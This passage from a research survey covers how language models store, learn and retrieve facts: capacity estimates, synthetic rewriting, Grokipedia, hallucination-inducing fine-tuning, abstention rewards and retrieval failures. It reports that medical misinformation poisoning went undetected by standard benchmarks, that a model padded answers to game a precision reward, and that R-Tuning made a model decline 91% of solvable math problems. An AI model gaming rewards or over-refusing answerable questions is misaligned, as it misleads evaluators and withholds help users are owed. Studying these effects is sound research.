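Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in their training text, so the figures are weak evidence about how a model handles a court case that appears on a single web page. They still qualify the account given by Kandpal and colleagues, because many of a frontier model's errors about rare facts may be failures of retrieval, and adding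 the same fact again in the same words might not fix them.

### How many facts fit

A model can also store only a limited amount of information, which researchers measure in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) add a birth city (200 options), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and a gender (2), for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

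They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million such people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing each weight to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

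A model with 7 billion parameters should therefore hold about 14 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for 294 million people, ignoring the bits needed to store their names. The table repeats the calculation for other training conditions. It extrapolates well beyond the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained.

| Training text | Bits per parameter | People a 7-billion-parameter model could store |
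|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| Each fact 100 times, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
| Each fact 100 times, seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 7 million |
| The same mixture, with useful text labelled | 0.5 | 74 million |

The third row is the best argument for filtering. Junk text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but only by 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times, so filtering mainly protects the rarer facts. Labelling the useful text recovers much of the loss without removing any junk. Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker in front of every useful passage, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned to store the marked text more efficiently without any explanation of the marker.

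Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits would exceed all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these contain about 20 billion words, so they are assuming, without having measured it, that a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. Real models of this size fall far short of holding that much knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, answers only about 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If the capacity estimate is even roughly right, such a model has plenty of room for these facts but did not learn them from its training text.

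Later estimates of capacity are of the same order of magnitude. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the upper part of the range based on the 3.6 reported in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives 2.2 bits per parameter when the parameters that represent words are counted, and 0.72 when they are left out.

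*How much do language models memorize?* reports that when there is more text than a model can hold, the total amount it memorises stays constant while the amount per item shrinks. Under this limit, the model probably retains frequent facts better than rare ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites analyses that support this and an experiment in which pruning the training data made better use of limited capacity.

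### Copies and duplicates

*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews evidence that careful removal of duplicates often improves a model's performance and that too much repetition can harm it. It also reports that repeating a passage reliably makes a model more likely to recite it word for word, and that models do better on questions about people and places that come up often. The biographies suggest that removing duplicates can help even if a model needs hundreds of exposures to learn a fact, because it learns facts about a person from different passages about them, whereas identical copies teach it the passage itself.

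Giving a trusted source extra weight has the same problem, because it repeats the same sentences. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on the Wikipedia pages that answer a set of 3,449 difficult questions. Its accuracy rose only from 7% to 16%, even though the pages contained every answer.

### Rewriting a small library

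Famous facts appear in many different forms in ordinary text, and rewriting is meant to give rare facts similar variety. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes a passage about how they are related. Repeating the second step for many pairs and triples expanded the collection about 350-fold, to 455 million tokens.

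Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on this text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without showing them to it. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2% (guessing would give 25%). Training on the original books instead slightly lowered accuracy, and simple rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew.

Retrieval did better, at 60.4%, and combining the two reached 62.6%. Rewriting therefore achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval, in a test where retrieval worked almost perfectly. When Yang and colleagues asked the models for longer summaries of the books from memory, the model trained on the original text added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more true and important points, with a small increase in false ones.

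It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which the source states some relations between pairs of things, and a model trained on it memorises only those. Each rewriting step picks two things at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from the first to the second, the new text states the link outright. With enough steps, the share of pairs the model knows approaches

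p + (1 − ρ)²

where p is the share that the source states, and ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)), with λ the average number of relations stated per item. If λ is 2, then ρ is about 0.20, so in a large collection the model ends up knowing about 63% of all pairs. It never learns the rest, because nothing in the source connects them. Rewriting of this kind can bring out what a source implies, but it can't fill a gap in the source.

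Lin and colleagues went further in 2025 with Active Reading, in which the model generates its own strategies for learning a document, such as a timeline, an analogy or a quiz. It then writes new training text using each strategy. The table shows accuracy on the questions based on Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

| What Llama 3.1 8B received | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
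|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7% | 6% |
| The documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 66% | 25% |
| No training, but the right document in the input | 66% | 44% |

The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading text did, so Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. On FinanceBench, where many questions require reasoning about the numbers, the model still did far better when it was given the document.

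The pages behind the Wikipedia questions make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding 16 times as many other pages lowered recall substantially. Lin and colleagues recovered much of the loss by making larger adjustments to the weights at each step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. They then rewrote all 6 million articles and trained a model called WikiExpert, which answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, about fifty times its size, answered 17.1% correctly.

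That result undercuts the quadrillion-parameter estimate, which assumed that the training text would stay much the same. The score is still modest, and it doesn't show how often WikiExpert abstained instead of guessing. On Natural Questions, which has more ordinary queries, WikiExpert scored 31%, against 42% for the large Llama. It also required a lot of training, at 8 trillion tokens; Yang and colleagues put the entire training text of a leading open model at about 15 trillion.

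### Textbook data and factual recall

Microsoft's Phi models are small and trained largely on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic "textbooks". A developer can generate these textbooks by asking a model for a lesson on a given topic for a given audience. They contain many worked explanations and few obscure names or dates. The Phi models do well on reasoning tests for their size, but Lin and colleagues note that they do poorly on factual knowledge, a capability their developers explicitly did not aim for.

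Training mainly on textbook data is a reasonable choice for a small model, given how much capacity junk can waste. But a filter that selects for explanation will also remove pages of election results or court records, so the model will never see the facts needed to answer questions about them. Conversely, when Lin and colleagues trained a model hard on Wikipedia facts, it lost some of its earlier abilities until they added ordinary text back in. A model trained mainly on textbook data is probably best suited to tasks where the prompt supplies the facts.

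### False text in the training data

Filtering for quality won't necessarily remove falsehoods, since a false page can be well written. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced about 0.001% of training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors than models trained on the original text, but scored about as well on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

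False text that makes up only one word in 100,000 of the collection can still matter, because its effect probably depends more on its share of the text about a particular subject. If only ten documents discuss a drug interaction, adding ten false ones makes half of what the model reads about it false. Rare subjects should therefore be the easiest to corrupt as well as the hardest to learn. Rewriting carries a similar risk, because a model that invents a detail while restating a rare fact may repeat it across many passages. EntiGraph reduces that risk by giving the writing model the source document each time.

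### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a far more ambitious kind of rewriting. His company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. He wrote that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much "garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The rewriting would add missing information and delete errors (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*).

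EntiGraph and Active Reading are meant to preserve the facts in the source while changing how the text presents them. Musk's plan would change the facts as well, so it depends on Grok correctly identifying which ones are wrong. Deleting errors could help where Grok is more accurate than its sources, but elsewhere the rewriting would add Grok's mistakes to the next version's training text.

The most visible product so far is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. It opened on 27 October 2025 with more than 885,000 articles, many copied or adapted from Wikipedia (Espinosa Wang, 2026, *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*). Musk said it would surpass Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (quoted in Sakshi Post, *Grokipedia will exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude*).

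Researchers have mostly compared Grokipedia's wording and sources with Wikipedia's, which is easier than checking millions of facts. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which collected nearly every article in the first days, cites an earlier review that found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia's articles on politics and conspiracy theories kept much the same account of who did what, but in more moralising language. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 articles on core topics. Academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's in 88% of the pairs, and Grokipedia cited fewer sources per thousand words.

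The best evidence on accuracy comes from a very small sample. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read the articles about himself for *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600 words and none in Wikipedia's 700. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have made up entirely. A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. Adair also found that Grokipedia was good at finding details that Wikipedia lacked.

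Grokipedia's system for correcting errors has been unreliable. Readers can suggest edits, but by February 2026 Grok was proposing most of the changes as well as approving them, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, citing an analysis by DiResta and Robertson (2026), *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, reported that none of the site's six million articles changed between 24 April and early August. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

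No published measurement appears to show that any of this makes a model more accurate. A fair test would train two identical models, one on Grokipedia and one on the matching Wikipedia articles, and ask both the same questions. Active Reading shows that model-written text can improve recall, but not that a model can make the text it rewrites more accurate.

### Who decides what is true

Critics also object to one company deciding what counts as an error. Franziska Heine, who heads Wikimedia Germany, considers Grokipedia full of bias, citing its articles on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and on an alleged genocide of white South Africans. Espinosa Wang adds that xAI has not published the rules it uses to review corrections. The researcher Nina Jankowicz worries that a system presented as neutral can introduce a slant that readers don't notice. If such text became training data, the slant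 would be even harder to notice, because the model's users would never see the articles.

People choose Grok's training text and instructions, which weakens Musk's argument that an encyclopedia without human authors has no political bias (The Indian Express, *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*). In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The Decoder reported that xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised.

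It seems that nobody who chooses training text can avoid deciding whom to trust. Musk accuses Wikipedia of a left-wing bias, and anyone who gives Wikipedia extra weight in a training mix is also making a judgment about trust. This makes openness more important. Wikipedia shows every change and who made it, so an outsider can dispute a particular edit. The problem hardly arises for birth dates and boiling points, the kinds of facts that most tests of recall cover. A higher score on such a test would therefore be little evidence that a rewritten account of a political dispute was fair.

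The choice also affects people who don't use Grok. In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, and Anthropic's Claude cited it too, according to The Indian Express. One model's errors can enter another model's answers this way, and perhaps later its training text.

### Facts that expire

Even well-curated pretraining text stops at some date. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that can change, so their finding that leading models encode 95–98% of facts doesn't cover facts such as who currently runs a company. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses point-in-time models, whose training text ends at a fixed date, to track how models acquire knowledge.

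Continued pretraining on recent text can help, but few documents state a new fact at first. The day after an election, a large text collection may have thousands of documents that name the old president and only a handful that name the new one. Yang and colleagues estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements to learn a fact. Rewriting could produce that many within days, though the model would need another training run. The older statements would still outnumber the new ones, so the developer would also need to date or remove them.

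## Fine-tuning on facts and on saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand questions with correct answers, to teach it new facts without another pretraining run, can make it less accurate. The model learns the new facts slowly, and once it has learned them it makes more mistakes about facts it already knew. Fine-tuning works better for teaching a model when to answer and when to abstain.

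### How new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers sampled according to its probabilities. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

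| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | The capital of Toledo District | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | Scott McGrew's occupation | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where Benedict is located | 36% |

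Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of facts unknown to the model. They stopped training either when the model's accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5–10 passes through the data, or after 50 passes, when it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other facts, and the model always answered, so any loss of accuracy meant more wrong answers.

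At the early stopping point, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes they did clear harm, and the harm grew with their share of the data. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here accuracy is a percentage, and k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In one such run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The effect was weaker but still present for seven types of question absent from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

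The damage is easiest to see when the training set contains only one category.

| Training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

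After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers on nearly half of the facts it had previously recalled most reliably. The most useful training examples were facts it recalled only some of the time, probably because they gave it practice at retrieving them.

The experiment tested only one model, on short answers. It also presented each fact as a single question repeated many times, and Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that repeating one wording teaches a model little. The result is therefore more a warning about ordinary fine-tuning than about methods such as Active Reading, which restate each fact in many ways. Developers have taken the warning seriously. For example, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining, according to Gekhman and colleagues.

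### Learning to answer without a basis

The usual explanation is that the model learns to give plausible answers instead of learning the facts. When a training question is familiar, the weights already connect it to the right answer, and fine-tuning strengthens that connection. When the question is unfamiliar and no such connection exists, the model can still reduce its training error by producing a typical answer for that kind of question, such as a plausible town. It then does the same with unfamiliar questions from users.

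In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing only the answers attached to unfamiliar examples. In a multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, one training set spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half of those answers were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right letter.

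Kang and colleagues repeated the test with trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but not only for unfamiliar questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not it could probably answer correctly. The labels have to match which questions the particular model can answer, so a developer can't simply reuse a set made for another model.

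This explains wrong answers to unfamiliar questions better than it explains why PaLM 2-S lost facts it knew well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that may help explain that loss. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts, where they could displace the right answer.

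### Knowing more or answering less

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the "I don't know" labels. Half the questions in their training set had answers the model didn't know, and they replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table converts these figures to shares of all questions. The last row shows a hypothetical model that declines as often as the relabelled model, but at random.

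| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 61.8% |
| Random declining (hypothetical) | 25.2% | 33.5% | 41.3% | 43.0% |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by 61%, but the model also gave fewer right answers, so the whole reduction came from answering fewer questions. If the model had gained knowledge or become better at recalling what it knew, it would have answered a larger share of all questions correctly.

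The last column shows whether a model declines the right questions. Declining at random would reduce wrong answers by 41% without making the remaining answers any more reliable. The relabelled model did much better than random declining, so it had learned something about the limits of its knowledge. Two models that decline at different rates can also be compared by making both answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

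### Training on preferences for accurate answers

"I don't know" is a poor label for a request such as "write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma", because a model may know some of the facts and not others. So in 2023 and 2024, researchers trained models to prefer the more accurate of two long answers.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and the biography's score was the share of claims that the article supported. The ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring one in each pair became the preferred answer.

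The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂))

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since training began. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

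For Llama 2 7B, the average number of wrong claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, while correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. In answers to medical questions, wrong claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct claims rose slightly, so the drop in errors did not come only from making fewer claims. The gains were smaller when training started from Meta's finished chat model, whose medical answers barely improved.

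Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia, which asked the model about each claim 20 times and scored the claim by how consistent the answers were. In biographies, it removed about as many errors as the Wikipedia version, but it also slightly reduced the number of correct claims. A later method, *Mask-DPO* (2025), scores individual sentences. It trains the model only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers, so training doesn't reinforce errors in the preferred answers.

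The source of the preferred answers affects the trained model's accuracy. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it had written without documents. Working without documents, the trained model got only 24% of its claims right, compared with 42% when both answers in each training pair came from the unaided model. The more accurate training text made the model less accurate, presumably because it contained facts the model didn't have.

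The same researchers found that ordinary preference training can also increase errors, because it often rewards longer and more detailed replies. To counter this, they had the model identify which requests call for facts, then trained it on its own answers to those requests. Llama 2 70B trained this way scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than with standard training, and was no worse at following instructions.

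### Rewards that tolerate abstention

Reinforcement learning trains a model on several of its own attempts at a question instead of on labelled answers, and makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, and the model guessed when a question was unfamiliar. When they changed the reward for abstaining to 0, it abstained instead. With that change, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

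Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a simpler rule:

- reward = +1 for a correct answer
- reward = 0 for an abstention
- reward = −1 for a wrong answer

The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If some attempts are wrong and the rest are abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more common. If some attempts are correct and the rest are abstentions, the abstentions score below average and become rarer. A reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else cannot favor abstentions over wrong answers, because it scores both the same.

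The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of questions, as shares of all questions. "R-Tuning" means fine-tuning the model to answer "I don't know" to any question it got wrong 256 times in a row.

| Training | Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | no | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | no | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
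| R-Tuning | no | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | no | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | no | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None added | yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | ~0% |
| TruthRL | yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by about 33 percentage points and left right answers almost unchanged, so the model got better at abstaining but gained no knowledge. With documents, right answers rose by nearly 7 points, so the model also got better at using them. The plain +1 or −1 reward produced more right answers in both settings, but the model stopped abstaining.

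If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so a higher r makes abstaining the better choice more often. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on one of the question sets, with documents supplied.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
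| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They consider 0 the best setting, but they judge by right answers minus wrong ones, which counts an abstention as zero. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.7 points for every point a right answer gains, +0.5 is the better setting. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* also found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off, and that larger models lost less accuracy at moderate settings.

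*KARL* (2026) criticises TruthRL and similar methods for still refusing too often and lowering accuracy. The comparison with the +1 or −1 reward supports this, since TruthRL gave 6 to 8 points fewer right answers. One response is to set the reward separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, starts from

reward for abstaining = 1 − p

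where p is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly. Abstaining then earns a lot on a hard question and little on an easy one. A correction lowers the reward if the model has been refusing too often and raises it if it has been refusing too rarely.

### Rewards for long answers

Rewarding long answers during training requires checking every claim in thousands of them. In 2024 this was too slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict each answer's score, counting +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. But a reward model can hallucinate too, and if it overrates an invented detail, training encourages more invented details.

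To solve this, they trained the reward model on answers written by the same pretrained model it was built from. Both models lack the same facts, so the training answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong, and the reward model learned to give such answers low scores. In film and book summaries, the share of true facts rose from 45% after ordinary fine-tuning to 80% with this reward model, compared with 54% with one trained on GPT-3.5's answers. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the new one said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

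Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made the checking itself faster, cutting it from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. Their reward for a properly formatted answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims and F is the number that web searches support. W is 1 if another model rates the answer above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason in writing before answering, and tried several versions of the reward on six sets of requests.

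| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Average precision | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

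The second version has the best factual scores but the least popular answers, because it had learned to pad its answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues recommend the third version as their main model. It halved the number of unsupported claims and added a few supported ones, so the improvement didn't come only from leaving claims out.

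Written reasoning may have helped the model recall facts it had stored but couldn't reach directly, as Calderon and colleagues observed in larger models. But reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this. On the same requests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 45%, ten percentage points below DeepSeek-V3. Also, no human checked the results, and the final evaluation verified claims by the same basic method as the training reward.

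Precision also doesn't account for facts that an answer omits. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore also targets recall, the share of relevant true facts that the answer includes. Nobody can list every relevant fact, so its reward relies on verified facts that the original model can state.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now report abstention along with accuracy in some system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests run without web search. The tests' main score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as on AA-Omniscience.

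Progress in training models to say "I don't know" has been uneven. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 likewise ranks first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses.

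OpenAI says it trains its models to recognise when they can't give a dependable answer and to say so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. It combines this training with human feedback and external tools. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* quotes the company's figure that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. Without the number of correct claims, the percentage doesn't show whether the model answers more questions correctly, declines more often or just writes shorter answers.

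### What a declined question costs

Wei and colleagues argue that a model which answers fewer questions but reliably abstains when unsure is far more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often invents answers, particularly in law and medicine. The argument is sound if the model loses few right answers for each wrong one it avoids, a ratio that researchers can calculate.

Suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining to answer does no harm. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the "I don't know" labels removed 34.6 points of wrong answers and 6.7 points of right ones, so they were worthwhile if k was above about 0.2, which almost any user would accept. If each declined question also did half as much harm as a right answer does good, because the user had to look elsewhere, k would need to be above about 0.8.

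Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it would have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the questions in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 83% of them and got 16% wrong. After R-Tuning, it declined 91% and solved only 2%. Wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points and right answers by 81, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than eight times as bad as a right one is good. A model trained with TruthRL declined 3% of the problems and solved 85%, so the excessive abstention came from how R-Tuning taught the model to abstain.

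In a long answer, the model can often keep what it knows and omit the rest, as with the puppets in *Sam and Friends*. A question about a single date or name doesn't allow such a partial answer, and how much a refusal harms the user depends largely on whether they can get the answer some other way. If the model has a search tool, it can look the fact up when it is uncertain.

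## Giving the model facts when it answers

Looking facts up works very well for short questions with one clear answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. This is close to the highest achievable score, because about 3% of the test's entries are faulty. WikiExpert, the model trained on a rewritten Wikipedia, scored 23.5% on the same test from memory.

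When Fan and colleagues asked for longer, detailed answers with citations, the best system they tested still hallucinated about 30% of the time with web search. These errors can arise at each step between the question and the answer, and each step can fail in a different way.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the entry fee of a small museum. The model writes a search query, and a search engine finds and ranks pages. Software then inserts the best passages into the model's input. The model uses them to write an answer and attaches a citation.

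Models with web search can still answer wrongly when the question contains a false detail. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six such models about the day's BBC News reports, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day in six languages for two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six scored above 90%. The researchers then put one false detail into each question and added the option "insufficient information to answer". GPT-5's score fell from 85% to 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. Grok 4 did best, at 70%.

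Search and ranking come next. Many systems turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, q and d, and rank passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. Passages on the same subject get similar embeddings. Unfortunately, a page with last year's entry fee is on the same subject as a page with this year's, so the score may hardly separate them. In the news study, 38.8% of the errors were failures to retrieve anything useful, and another 32.7% came from a relevant article whose details didn't answer the question. Three models classified the errors by majority vote, so the split is approximate, but most of the errors evidently arose before the model had the right text in front of it.

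Web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages for some questions. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions, and GPT-4.1 answered almost none of the hardest set correctly. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users run into this problem.

Inserting text into the prompt can lose the answer even after the search has found the right page. Search services often return a short snippet instead of the full text, and long documents have to be cut into passages. For example, a fee might be in one passage while the table heading that gives the year is in another.

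Then the model has to use what it has received. It may misread the passage or answer from memory instead, which may explain the answer that put the Neuse River west of Goldsboro. Even with the correct company filing, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 44% of the FinanceBench questions.

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim that the SimpleQA questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" cited the SimpleQA paper, which actually requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

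### Looking numbers up in a database

Using a database of official statistics avoids one of these difficulties, unreliable web pages. Data Commons, an open-source Google project, combines more than 250 billion data points from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried two methods of connecting Data Commons to Google's open Gemma models, and released the result as DataGemma.

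In the first, retrieval interleaved generation, the model writes its answer as usual but puts a short question for the database next to each number. It learned to do this from about 400 example answers. A separate program breaks each question into a variable, a place and an operation such as ranking, matches these to one of a small set of templates, and fetches the figure. The reader sees the model's number and the database's number side by side, with the source.

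The second method retrieves data before the model answers. A small fine-tuned model turns the user's question into several questions for the Data Commons database, which returns tables. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the answer with those tables in its input. The inputs averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, because comparing places can require figures for all 50 US states or 194 countries over many years.

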